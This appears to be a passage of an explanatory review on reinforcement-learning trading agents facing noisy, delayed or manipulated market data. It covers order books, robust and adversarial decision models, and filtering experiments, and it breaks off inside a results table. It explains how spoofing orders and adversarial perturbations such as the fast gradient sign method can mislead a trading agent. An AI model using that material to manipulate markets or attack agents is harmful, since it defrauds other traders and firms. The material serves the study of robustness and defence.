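# Reinforcement-learning trading agents and noisy or manipulated market data

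## What a trading agent observes and how its data can go wrong

A trading agent is a computer program that places orders in a financial market without a person approving each one. One way to produce such a program is reinforcement learning, in which the program learns when to buy and sell instead of following rules written by the developer. The program tries actions, a scoring rule gives each result a number (the reward), and a training procedure adjusts the program to choose high-scoring actions more often. Most of this training uses recorded prices or a simulated market. After training, the agent's orders depend on the data it receives, which may be noisy, late, wrong or planted.

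### One trading step

Huang (2018), in *Financial Trading as a Game*, built a currency-trading agent that receives an observation, a list of 198 numbers, every 15 minutes. Three give the time, 192 give the eight latest changes in price and in trading volume for each of twelve currency pairs, and three encode the agent's own position. The agent then outputs an action: +1 to hold a long position (which gains if the price rises), −1 to hold a short one (which gains if it falls), or 0 to hold nothing. After the price moves, the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the portfolio's new value to its old value.

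Suppose the portfolio is worth 100,000, the agent goes from no position to a long one of 100,000 units, and the price rises from 1.1000 to 1.1010. The position gains 100, the trade costs 0.80 at the spread Huang assumed, and the reward is log(100,099.2/100,000), about 0.00099. With the action −1, the agent would have lost 100.80, for a reward of about −0.00101. The agent then receives its next observation.

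An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. A value function gives the total reward to expect from a given situation onwards if the agent follows its policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. A Q-value gives the total to expect if the agent takes a particular action first and then follows its policy. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) uses these standard definitions. Q-learning estimates Q-values from experience. After each step, it moves the estimate for the chosen action towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The resulting policy picks the action with the highest estimate, so when the estimates for buying and selling are close, a small change in the input can turn a purchase into a sale. Actor-critic methods train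 an actor that chooses actions alongside a critic that estimates how good they are.

Even perfect data leaves out much of the market. Huang notes that no agent can observe what every other participant currently thinks of it.

### Three tasks and two measures of success

*A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into three tasks. In portfolio management, the agent spreads money over several assets and revises the split as conditions change. In optimal execution, the agent has to buy or sell a predetermined quantity before a deadline while keeping trading costs low. It usually trades in pieces, because one large order would move the price against it. In market making, the agent continuously offers both to buy and to sell. It earns the difference between its two prices and risks a loss on the assets it holds in the meantime.

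A trading agent's inputs depend on its task. Some portfolio agents use news and social-media posts as well as prices. Execution agents tend to use the orders waiting in the market. *RL-Exec* (Duflot and Robineau, 2025) trained an agent to sell bitcoin using the 20 best price levels on each side of the market. In a simulation based on records from February 2020, the agent beat two simple selling schedules by 0.02 to 0.03 percent over half an hour and by about 0.23 percent over two hours. The test covered only one asset and one month, but with margins this small, even minor data errors could erase the gain.

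Researchers usually score a trading policy by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns (their volatility). Drawdown is the fall from a peak in portfolio value to the following low. A portfolio that climbs from 100 to 120 and then drops to 90 has a drawdown of 25 percent. The Sharpe ratio alone is not enough to judge a policy, because similar ratios can accompany very different drawdowns. Huang's agent had a Sharpe ratio of 1.7 on the Australian dollar against the US dollar and 1.8 on the Canadian dollar against the yen, but its largest drawdown was about 7 percent on the first pair and 25 percent on the second.

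Scores like these probably overstate the agents' performance. Bai and colleagues found that most of the portfolio papers they reviewed assumed zero slippage or did not discuss it. Slippage is the gap between the price a trader expects and the price it gets.

### The limit order book

An exchange keeps a limit order book for each asset. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, and if nobody will trade at that price, it waits in the book. A market order trades immediately at the best available price. Waiting buy orders are called bids, and waiting sell orders are called asks. The spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask, and the mid price is halfway between them. Among orders at the same price, the earliest is filled first.

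Traders can cancel unfilled orders, and often do. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, counted 41,554 new limit orders and 38,791 full or partial cancellations in one hour of recorded data.

Take a book whose best bid is for 500 shares at 100.00 and whose best ask is for 300 shares at 100.02. The mid price is 100.01. Two common summaries also use the sizes:

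- Imbalance = (bid size − ask size) / (bid size + ask size) = (500 − 300)/800 = 0.25.
- Size-weighted price = (ask price × bid size + bid price × ask size) / (bid size + ask size) = (100.02 × 500 + 100.00 × 300)/800 = 100.0125.

The second formula multiplies each price by the size on the opposite side, so a larger bid size moves the result towards the ask. Duflot and Robineau give their agent both quantities and call the second the micro-price. Pulido, Rosenbaum and Sfendourakis (2023), in *Understanding the worst-kept secret of high-frequency trading*, call it the weighted mid-price and reserve "micro-price" for a more elaborate estimate.

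Traders watch imbalance because it helps predict the mid price, which is likely to jump up when imbalance is close to 1 and down when it is close to −1. Pulido and colleagues cite several empirical studies that confirm this. *Trade arrival dynamics and quote imbalance in a limit order book* (2013) reports that the next move is typically well below the spread even when the book is very lopsided, so buying at the ask and selling at the bid on this signal alone would not be profitable. An execution agent or a market maker has to trade anyway, and can still use the signal to decide when.

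Now a trader adds a sell order for 600 shares at 100.02, meaning to cancel it. The ask side grows to 900, the imbalance becomes (500 − 900)/1,400, or −0.29, and the size-weighted price falls to about 100.007. Nothing has traded, and the best bid, best ask and mid price have not changed. But the size-weighted price has crossed from above the mid to below it, and an agent with stock to sell may now hurry to sell it at 100.00, perhaps to the trader who placed the 600-share order.

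Spoofing is placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. Many honest orders are also cancelled, so what distinguishes a spoof is the trader's intention, which the order book does not record.

The deceptive sell order does not have to be at the best price, where a buyer might take it. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work that found spoofing orders deep in the book. If the next price level on each side holds 400 shares, a false order to sell 600 more at 100.03 leaves the top-level imbalance at 0.25 but lowers the two-level imbalance from 0.125 to −0.18. An agent that reads 20 levels can therefore be misled by false orders at more prices.

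### How the data goes wrong

Spoofing is one of six kinds of trouble that differ in who can cause them and at what price.

| Kind of corruption | Who or what causes it | Access it needs | Cost to the person who causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Ordinary trading | None | None |
| Stale or delayed data | Slow networks and software; an attacker who floods a server | For an attacker, a server reachable over the network | Generating the traffic; legal risk |
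| Feed errors | Faults at the exchange, the data vendor or the trading firm | None, since nobody intends them | None; the loss falls on the user |
| Feed altered in transit | An intruder or an insider | A point between the data source and the agent | The break-in and the legal risk, but no trading capital |
| Real orders meant to mislead | Any trader | An ordinary trading account | Capital, fees, unwanted trades, legal risk |
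| False text | Anyone who can publish | A news or social-media source that the agent reads | Little to publish; more to look credible; legal risk |

Noise differs from the other data problems because the figures are accurate. The price did move, but the move carried no information about the next one, so checking the feed against a second source doesn't help. Bai and colleagues count this low ratio of signal to noise, together with the shortage of data, among the main obstacles to advanced models in finance.

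Late data shows the market as it was a moment earlier. Duflot and Robineau build a small fixed delay into their simulator so that the agent cannot profit from prices that are no longer available. They also delete records with duplicate timestamps, invalid best prices or a spread of zero or less. Filters like these catch impossible values but miss wrong prices that look plausible.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies* (Faghan, Piazza and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of where an attacker can tamper with a trading agent's data. An agent may draw on exchange data, market indicators and social media, and an attacker who intercepts the connection can alter or delay these observations. The reward is harder to tamper with because it usually comes from the firm's own accounts. As evidence that interception is feasible, the paper cites an industry review in which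 64 percent of trading applications sent login or trading data over unencrypted channels. The review covered popular desktop, mobile and web platforms, so it is weak evidence about the dedicated connections of large trading firms.

A spoofer doesn't have to break into a system but does risk money, because other traders can fill the false orders. In the snapshot, the spoofer's offer to sell 600 shares is queued behind genuine offers to sell 300. A buyer who wants 900 shares will take them all, and the spoofer will have sold 60,012 worth of stock without wanting to.

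### What the attacker knows

An attacker who can alter an agent's data may not know how the agent will respond. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, a gray-box attacker knows part of them, and a black-box attacker knows none of them. Definitions vary between papers. Faghan and colleagues use only two levels, and call an attack white-box when the attacker knows enough of the model's parameters to compute an effective change directly.

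An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to make the model err. The simplest way to make one is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each input number would increase the model's error, then shifts every number by the same small amount in the direction that increases it. This calculation requires the model's weights. An outsider who doesn't have them can try recording what the agent does in many situations, training a copy, and using the copy to calculate the changes. On an exchange where orders are anonymous, the outsider would first have to work out which orders come from the agent.

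### A false picture or a changed market

Schott and colleagues distinguish corrupted observations from changed dynamics, either of which can result from an attack or from chance. When observations are corrupted, the agent sees false data about an unchanged market, which does harm only if it changes the agent's action. When the dynamics change, the agent sees correct data, but the market behaves differently from the one in which the agent trained. A single altered step then affects everything that follows, whatever the agent does. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this distinction to classify attacks.

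Altered and delayed feeds are both forms of observation corruption. Spoofing changes the order book itself rather than the agent's view of it, although researchers often simulate it by editing the agent's inputs. The spoof order's 600 shares are really in the book, and the agent sees them correctly. Other traders see them too, and some may respond. Schott and colleagues class any interference with the state itself as a change of dynamics, and by that definition a spoof order changes the dynamics. False news works in a similar way once other traders read it and move the price.

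*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) suggests that attacks on the environment may be more realistic than attacks on an agent's sensors or controllers, because they require no electronic tampering. In a market, though, an attacker has to trade to change the environment.

### Recorded markets and artificial ones

Most tests of trading policies are replay experiments, in which the agent trades on recorded data and its orders do not affect later prices. For this to be sound, Bai and colleagues write, the situation must split into a market part, which evolves regardless of the agent's actions, and a private part, such as cash and holdings, which follows by known arithmetic. Huang relies on the same assumption when he computes the reward for actions the agent did not take, like the −0.00101 above. The assumption is reasonable for a small portfolio but not for the execution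 of large orders, where the agent must manage market impact (the price change that an order itself causes). Bai and colleagues observe that many execution papers ignore this impact.

Manipulation makes the assumption even less realistic. An experimenter can add 600 shares to a recorded order book and see how the agent responds, but no recorded trader will react to them or buy them, and the false order costs nothing. Duflot and Robineau partly address this by adding a formula for market impact to their replay, so that the agent's own sales push the price down for a while, but other participants still don't respond.

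In the interactive simulation used by Balch and colleagues, hundreds of simple programs place their own orders in an artificial market, and prices emerge from everyone's orders. The researchers concede that nobody can be sure such a market is realistic. The effect of spoofing depends heavily on how the designer writes the background traders. If they set their prices from private estimates of value and never look at the order book, a spoofer can deceive only the agent under test.

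## What theory says about acting on false observations

The usual mathematical description of a task like Huang's currency trading is a Markov decision process. At each step the market and the account are in some state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward R, and the next state s′ follows with a probability p(s′|s, a) that depends only on the present state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The agent's goal is the policy π with the highest expected total:

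maximise over π: E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

In this basic version, the agent sees s correctly and knows, or has trained on, the right probabilities p. Three extensions relax these assumptions. They lead to different advice because they differ in who or what determines the error.

### Random errors and a hidden state

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, treat the case in which the agent never sees s itself. It sees an observation o, which occurs with a known probability in each true state. The total to maximise is the same, but the policy may now use everything the agent has seen and done:

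maximise over π: E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)], where aₜ depends on (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

The agent can keep a belief state instead of storing this history. A belief state gives a probability for each possible true state, and the agent updates it after every action and observation, as Wu and colleagues describe. Boutilier and Poole warn in *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations* that finding the best policy this way takes a lot of computation.

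Suppose a market is either rising or falling, with equal probability, and an indicator is right 70 percent of the time. After one "rising" reading, the agent should put the chance of a rising market at 0.70. After two, the estimate should be 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84. If the third reading is "falling", the estimate drops back to 0.70, so one false reading does not reverse the agent's view.

This arithmetic is correct only if the errors are independent and occur at the known rate. Someone who controls the indicator can send two "rising" readings in a falling market and leave the agent 84 percent sure that the market is rising. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces a separate model because fixed observation probabilities cannot represent an opponent who picks the worst error each time.

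### An opponent who chooses the observation

In their state-adversarial decision process, an opponent ν replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), from a permitted set B(s). The set usually contains only close neighbours of s. The agent acts on the false state while the market moves on from the true one:

maximise over π the minimum over ν of: E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)], where aₜ follows π(·|ν(sₜ)) and ν(s) is in B(s)

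The opponent knows the policy and the true state, which in trading means a white-box attacker with a live view of the market. It always replaces a given state with the same false one.

Errors chosen by an attacker can do far more harm than random errors of the same size. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent to control a simulated humanoid robot, and it scored about 5,270 points undisturbed. With random errors in its observations, kept within a fixed limit, it scored about 5,650. The strongest attack within the same limit cut the score to 884. A trading agent that copes with random noise may therefore still fail against an attacker, although controlling a robot is only loosely comparable to trading.

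### An opponent who chooses the market

A robust decision process leaves the observations alone and makes the transition probabilities uncertain. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, starts from the fact that analysts estimate these probabilities from limited historical data. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, also warn that the best policy can be very sensitive to them. The agent prepares for the worst market in an uncertainty set 𝒫:

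maximise over π the minimum over p in 𝒫 of: E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

Suppose a lopsided order book has preceded a price rise in 54 percent of past cases, and a purchase wins or loses one unit and costs 0.02. At that rate, buying earns an average of 0.54 − 0.46 − 0.02 = 0.06. If the data are consistent with any rate from 50 to 58 percent, the worst case is an average loss of 0.02, so the robust agent does not buy. If more data narrow the range to 52–56 percent, the worst case is an average gain of 0.02, so it buys.

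Iyengar needs one further condition, rectangularity, to make the problem easy to solve. It means that the opponent's choice in one state, for one action, never restricts its later choices. The robust value then follows from a step-by-step equation:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of: E[R + γV(s′)]

Under this condition the agent needs neither memory nor randomness, and the computation takes only modestly longer than the ordinary one. But the condition can describe an implausible opponent. If the signal either works at 58 percent all day or has stopped working and stays at 50, an agent could find out which by watching the morning's trades. A rectangular opponent, however, can switch to 50 whenever the agent is about to buy, so the agent learns nothing from the morning. Iyengar concedes that such an opponent is not always appropriate. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an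 introduction to the field, covers uncertainty sets that restrict the opponent further, and researchers have also built sets specifically for finance.

Spoofing fits the robust process better than the state-adversarial one because it changes the market itself, so the same imbalance predicts less than it did in training. An altered data feed fits the state-adversarial process directly.

### The best attack, and why a best defence may not exist

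Once the agent's policy is fixed, the opponent's task is itself a Markov decision process, as Zhang and colleagues prove. The opponent's state is the true market state, its action is the false state it displays, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. If it displays ŝ, the next state follows with probability Σₐ π(a|ŝ)p(s′|s, a), because the policy turns ŝ into an action and the market responds to that action. The value left to the agent is:

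V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of: Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a)[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

An attacker can therefore use reinforcement learning to find an attack. In a finite problem, a best attack always exists and can be deterministic. It also takes later steps into account, so an attacker might let an agent build up a large holding undisturbed and falsify the data only when tricking the agent into selling would cost it the most.

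*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that acts on false observations as, in effect, following a different policy. The attacker's power depends on which other policies it can produce by swapping one observed state for another.

The defender's problem is harder. Zhang and colleagues show why with three states and two actions, stay and move. Moving leads from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. It earns 1 in state 1 and nothing elsewhere. Staying earns 1 in states 2 and 3 and nothing in state 1. The discount factor is 0.99, and the opponent may display any of the three states. (The appendix lists some transitions incorrectly, but its values follow from these rules.)

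| Policy | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 | Value from state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in 1, stay in 2 and 3, with no opponent | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, attacked | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move, attacked | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin, attacked | 50 | 50 | 50 |

An opponent that can falsify observations can defeat a policy that is optimal when observations are accurate, by showing it a state that calls for the wrong action. The opponent can't influence an agent that chooses actions by coin toss, because that agent behaves the same way whatever it observes.

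A policy that is best from every starting state would have to match the highest attacked value in every column. To get 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must always stay there. Since the opponent can display state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3, the agent must also stay whenever it sees state 1, and then it earns nothing when it really is in state 1. So no stationary policy, meaning one that responds only to the current observation and in the same way at every step, is best from every starting state. An agent that knows where it will start can still choose sensibly, because the coin is better from state 1 and staying is better from states 2 and 3.

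Zhang and colleagues suggest using policies with memory, and in this example memory recovers nearly all the reward. The agent stays once and checks its reward. If it earned 1, it keeps staying. If it earned 0, it must be in state 1, so it moves and then stays for good. The agent earns 99 when it starts in state 1 and 100 when it starts in any other state, whatever the opponent displays.

The method works because the reward has not been falsified. This is often realistic in trading because the reward usually comes from the firm's own accounts, as Faghan and colleagues noted. But the profit from a real trade is noisy, so an agent might need many losing trades to detect a false feed this way.

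### How much value an attack can remove

Although no best policy may exist, the damage to any given policy has a limit. Zhang and colleagues measure how far the action probabilities change when the agent sees ŝ instead of s. Their measure is the total variation distance D, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one set of action probabilities into the other. If the chances of buying, holding and selling change from 60, 30 and 10 percent to 50, 35 and 15 percent, D is 0.10. Their theorem is:

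largest loss of value from any starting state ≤ α × largest D between any state and its permitted replacements

The paper gives α as 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest absolute reward. This is slightly too small, because the proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one term. With that factor restored, α is 2/(1 − γ)² times the largest absolute reward.

A two-state example shows that the printed version can fail. In the good state, the right action earns 1 and keeps the agent there. The wrong action loses 1 and sends it to a bad state, where it loses 1 at every step from then on. The agent errs one time in a thousand when it sees the bad state and never when it sees the good one. With γ = 0.9, the good state has a value of 10. An opponent who always displays the bad state reduces that to 9.802, a loss of 0.198. This exceeds the limit of 0.182 given by the printed constant, 182, but not the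 limit of 0.2 given by the corrected constant, 200. At γ = 0.99 the two constants differ by only about 1 percent, so the theorem's practical conclusion still holds.

That message is weaker than it looks because the corrected bound improves on an obvious limit only when D is below 1 − γ. If no reward exceeds 1 in size, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ) in total. At γ = 0.99, the bound is lower than this limit only if every permitted change moves less than 1 percent of the action probability. A Q-learning agent that always takes the highest-valued action has a D of either 0 or 1, so the bound is informative only if no permitted change alters the agent's action.

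The theorem is more useful as a guide to training. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for acting differently in neighbouring states. One version of their humanoid agent scored 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest attack they tried. An agent trained on attacked observations half the time scored only 234 even without an attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) instead alternates between training the agent and training its attacker.

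### A worked example: buying on a signal

In trading, losses depend less closely on changed actions than the theorem suggests. Suppose a signal x follows the standard normal distribution and a purchase earns exactly x. An agent that buys when x is above 0 and otherwise does nothing earns an expected profit of 0.399 per decision.

An attacker who can shift the displayed x by up to 0.1 can reverse the decision only when the true x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, which happens 8.0 percent of the time. The average |x| in those cases is only about 0.05, so the expected loss across all decisions is small, at 0.0040, or 1.0 percent of the profit.

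For small shifts, the share of reversed decisions grows in proportion to the shift, while the lost profit grows with its square:

| Largest shift | Decisions reversed | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 23% |

Random normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 would reverse 3.2 percent of decisions and cost 0.5 percent of the profit.

Smoothing the policy makes matters worse in this example. Suppose the agent buys with a probability that rises gradually with x, following the normal distribution function: 50 percent at x = 0 and 84 percent at x = 1. Its profit falls to 0.282 before any attack, and the same shift of 0.1 now removes about 6 percent of that. The worst loss at any single x falls from 0.1 to about 0.025, as expected from the theorem, but the attacker can now change the buying probability at every x, including where a purchase is worth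 a lot.

Trading costs can raise the loss from the attack well above 1 percent. If each purchase costs 0.7 but the agent was trained without costs and still buys whenever x is above 0, its profit is only 0.049 before the attack. The attacker provokes purchases when x is just below 0, and each one loses slightly more than 0.7. This removes 61 percent of the profit. An agent trained with the cost buys only when x is above 0.7. It earns 0.143 and loses just 2.2 percent of that to the attack, because trades near its threshold gain or lose almost nothing after the cost.

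Costs also add up when an agent reconsiders its position at every step. If the true signal stays at 0.05 for ten steps and each purchase or sale costs 0.3, an undisturbed agent buys once, earns 0.05 ten times and finishes 0.20 ahead. An attacker who alternately displays 0.15 and −0.05 makes the agent buy five times and sell five times, so it holds the asset for only five steps and loses 2.75.

The other danger is a policy that changes abruptly where a lot of money is at stake. If the original agent, with no trading costs, treated any reading above 2 as a feed error and stayed out, its profit would fall to 0.345. The attacker could also push a genuine reading of 1.95 over the limit and cancel a purchase worth 1.95. Only 0.6 percent of readings lie between 1.9 and 2, but without those trades the agent would lose another 0.0116, nearly three times as much as from all the reversals around 0.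 A neural network can have similar jumps that its developer never chose and does not know about.

### What the models leave out

In all three models, the opponent can interfere for free. Suppose instead that the attacker of the simple agent, which buys above 0, gains whatever the agent loses but pays 0.05 for each shift. Reversing a decision is then profitable only when |x| is between 0.05 and 0.1. The attacker interferes half as often, in 4 percent of cases, but still does three-quarters of the damage because the attacks it gives up are the least valuable ones. At a price of 0.1 per shift, no attack is profitable. A spoofer's costs are less predictable, since they depend on whether someone fills the false orders.

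The opponent in the models minimises the agent's reward, while a manipulator wants a profit. Other traders may gain some of what the agent loses, and an attack that ruins the agent may earn the manipulator nothing.

The state-adversarial model accounts for detection only through the size of B(s), on the assumption that small changes are hard to notice. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that size is a poor measure of how noticeable a change is. They instead consider whether a false observation looks like something the environment could produce and whether it could plausibly follow what the agent has just seen. Their attack generates realistic false images, such as a street view with the pedestrian removed. It cut agents' rewards by more than half in several environments and defeated the defences they tested,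 although their attacker knew the policy, the defences and the true state at every moment.

The same objection to small-change limits applies to market data. A price of 100.003 is close to 100.00, but on an exchange that quotes in whole cents it is obviously false. A genuine order book from ten seconds ago may differ a great deal from the current one and still look normal. A small-change limit also permits edits that no spoofer could make, because a spoofer can add orders to the book but cannot cancel other people's bids.

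A limit on the change at each step also ignores how long an attack continues. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) limits the total change over a whole episode when computing certified bounds, which are guaranteed minimum scores under attack. If the total is the square root of the summed squares, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can shift one observation by 0.1 or a hundred observations by 0.01 each. The paper also replaces the expected total reward with a measure that penalises variable results. Standard objectives don't include this penalty, so a policy can score well on them and still suffer a drawdown that would close the account.

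## Experiments with random noise, and methods for filtering it

Random noise can enter a trading agent's rewards, the forecasts it receives, or its observations of the market's current state. Noisy rewards matter only during training, because the finished policy no longer uses them. Noise in the forecasts or observations also affects every trade the agent makes after training.

### Noise in the rewards

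In *Deep differentiable reinforcement learning and optimal trading*, Jaisson (2022) simulated an asset whose expected return drifts up and down. The agent sees the expected return exactly and chooses a position. Its reward is the position multiplied by the return, minus trading costs and a penalty for risk. Jaisson calculated the reward from the expected return in one version and from the realised return in the other. The realised return includes random movements about 20 times as large as the expected part (a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5 percent).

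With the noise, the agent needed about 4,000 training steps instead of 1,500 to reach 99 percent of the best reward. After full training, its strategy was indistinguishable from one learned without noise.

The delay was short because the agent had so much data. Each training step used 1,024 simulated paths of 50 periods, or 51,200 returns. Averaging that many returns divides the noise by about 226, to less than a tenth of the signal. But 4,000 such steps use about 205 million periods, or more than 800,000 years of daily prices for one asset. Jaisson's method also needs exact formulas for the market and the trading costs to calculate how a different action would have changed the reward.

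In *Deep Deterministic Portfolio Optimization* (2020), Chaouki, Hardiman and colleagues replaced those formulas with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method that learns only from the states and rewards it encounters. They trained 16 agents, differing only in their random starting point, in each of three simulated markets where the best or nearly best strategy was known. The noise was ten times the size of the signal in two markets and four times in the one with a cap on positions.

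| Simulated market | Reward of the reference strategy | Average agent, no noise | Average agent, noisy rewards | Worst agent, noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rises with the square of the trade | 0.681 | 0.665 | 0.596 | 0.415 |
| Cost proportional to the trade | 0.254 | 0.241 | 0.181 | 0.135 |
| Proportional cost, capped position | 0.901 | 0.856 | 0.842 | 0.803 |

With proportional costs and no cap, noise cut the average agent's reward from 95 to 71 percent of the reference reward. The figures for the capped market leave out agents whose training failed, which makes that market look easier than it was. The paper gives no median for the agents exposed to noise in the capped market, which suggests that more than half of them failed.

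There was less noise here than in Jaisson's experiment, but it did more lasting damage. The learning method probably explains part of the difference. In a harder market, with one slow and one fast forecast, Jaisson found that DDPG earned only 87 percent of the reward his own method did, even without noise.

Another possible cause is prioritised replay, which Chaouki and colleagues used. The agent stores its past experiences and trains more often on the ones it predicted badly. When rewards are noisy, a bad prediction often reflects only unusual luck. Nagy, Calliess and Zohren (2023), in *Asynchronous Deep Double Duelling Q-Learning for Trading-Signal Execution*, found that prioritised replay made their agent train repeatedly on the noisiest cases and learn worse, so they sampled past experiences with equal probability instead.

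### Noise in the forecast

Nagy and colleagues gave a Q-learning agent a deliberately imperfect forecast of Apple's share price. They looked up the average price over the next ten seconds and classed it as a fall, a rise or little change. They then drew a random probability for each class, weighted slightly towards the correct one. At low, medium and high noise, a draw gave the correct class an average probability of 44, 39 and 35 percent, compared with 33 percent for a pure guess. The agent saw a running average of these draws, with 90 percent of the weight on the previous average and 10 percent on the new draw.

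The agent could place an order for one share every tenth of a second and hold up to ten shares long or short. The researchers trained it on the first trading hour of each day over four and a half months of 2012 and tested it on the 31 trading days that followed. They compared it with a simple rule that traded immediately whenever the forecast pointed up or down. The agent's total return was 21 percentage points higher than the rule's at low noise, 15 at medium noise and 32 at high noise.

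At high noise, the rule lost money and the agent roughly broke even. The agent had learned to trade less than agents with better forecasts. The rule traded more as the noise grew, because the forecast changed direction more often.

When Nagy and colleagues repeated the experiment with data from 2022, the agent again beat the rule at low and medium noise. But at high noise it lost money, much as the rule did, and never learned to stop trading, which would have been better. This doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that reinforcement learning gives a similar benefit at every noise level.

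The researchers suspect that the agent did not explore enough. It used epsilon-greedy exploration, usually taking the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. Six of its seven actions were orders and one was to wait, so most random choices led to a trade. When it did wait, it could trade again a tenth of a second later. It would therefore rarely have gone long without trading, and price noise would have hidden the small saving from a single skipped order.

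This explanation is plausible, but Nagy and colleagues did not test it by retraining the agent with another form of exploration. The reward may also have contributed, because early in training it included a bonus for holding shares in the direction of the forecast. By the time the bonus faded, the agent had learned to trade on the forecast and would have had to unlearn that habit.

It is also unclear how much of the agent's advantage came from handling noise. The agent could read 100 past states of the order book, while the rule used only the forecast, so some of the gain may have come from better timing and pricing of orders.

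### How filters work

A filter estimates a true value by combining several noisy observations of it. Nagy and colleagues' experiment uses a simple filter, a running average. If the errors in the observations are independent, the average reduces their standard deviation to 23 percent of the original. However, it is slow to reflect real changes. Ten steps after the true value suddenly changes, the average has moved only 65 percent of the way to the new value.

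A denoising autoencoder is a neural network that learns to remove noise. Its developer adds random errors to recorded observations and trains the network to reproduce the originals. Its narrow middle layer prevents it from copying every number, so it must rely on patterns that several inputs share. If eleven currencies fall against the dollar and the quote for a twelfth jumps, the network will tend to pull the odd quote back towards the others. The agent then receives the numbers from the middle layer instead of the raw data. Li, Zheng and Zheng proposed trading agents with such autoencoders in *Deep Robust Reinforcement Learning for Practical Algorithmic Trading* (2019).

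The method has a weakness in finance, because the "clean" original is a market price that already contains noise. The autoencoder learns to remove the errors its developer added, which may not resemble the market's own. It may also discard the predictable part of the return, which the agent needs. At the 5 percent signal-to-noise ratio in Jaisson's experiment, that part accounts for only about a quarter of one percent of the variance, so a network that drops it can reconstruct the data almost as well as one that keeps it.

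An attention layer can also act as a filter. It gives each past observation a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the layer calculates the scores from the data, it can learn to give uninformative observations little weight. If all three observations are equally noisy, though, these uneven weights leave 71 percent of the noise, while equal weights would leave 58 percent.

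Autoencoders and attention layers both make the agent's network larger, which may improve its results even if they filter out no noise. A fair test would compare the agent with one that uses an ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same data and with the same amount of tuning.

*Reinforced Deep Markov Models With Applications in Automatic Trading* (Ferreira, 2020) combines a filter for incomplete and noisy data with a learned model of the market and a planning method that allows for uncertainty about the market's state. The system outperformed Q-learning benchmarks at optimal execution, including versions with forecasting models. Because the system has several new parts, that comparison cannot show how much the filter contributed, so Ferreira also ran ablation studies, which remove or change individual components to measure each one's effect.

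### Inferring a hidden market regime

Macrì, Jaimungal and Lillo (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trading with partial information*, compared several ways of giving an agent information about a hidden state. In their simplest simulated market, the price drifts, with random disturbances, towards a level that switches at random between 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The agent sees the price but not the level, or regime, so this is a partially observed decision process.

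If the agent knows the rules of the market, it can use an exact filter, which keeps a belief state over the three regimes. The update works as it did for the rising or falling market, except that the filter first allows for the chance that the regime has just switched.

Suppose the price is 1.00 and the three regimes, with levels of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, are equally likely. With the paper's settings, the next price averages 0.94 if the level is 0.9, 1.00 if it is 1.0, and 1.06 if it is 1.1. The standard deviation is 0.059 in each case. If the next price is 0.94, the probability of the lowest level rises from 33 to 59 percent. If the price after that is 0.88, it rises to 85 percent.

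A trader doesn't usually know the switching rates and other settings that this calculation needs, so Macrì and colleagues trained a recurrent network to estimate the probabilities from recent prices. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. Given the past 10 prices, the network's estimates differed from the exact probabilities by an average total variation distance of 0.09. Estimates based on the past 100 prices were less accurate, with an average distance of 0.12.

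DDPG agents were then trained with different information, and each was tested on 500 simulated episodes. In the harder markets, the speed at which the price returns to its level also switches, and in the hardest, the volatility does too.

| Information added to the price and the agent's holdings | Reward when the level switches | Reward when the level and speed switch | Reward when the level, speed and volatility switch |
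|---|---|---|---|
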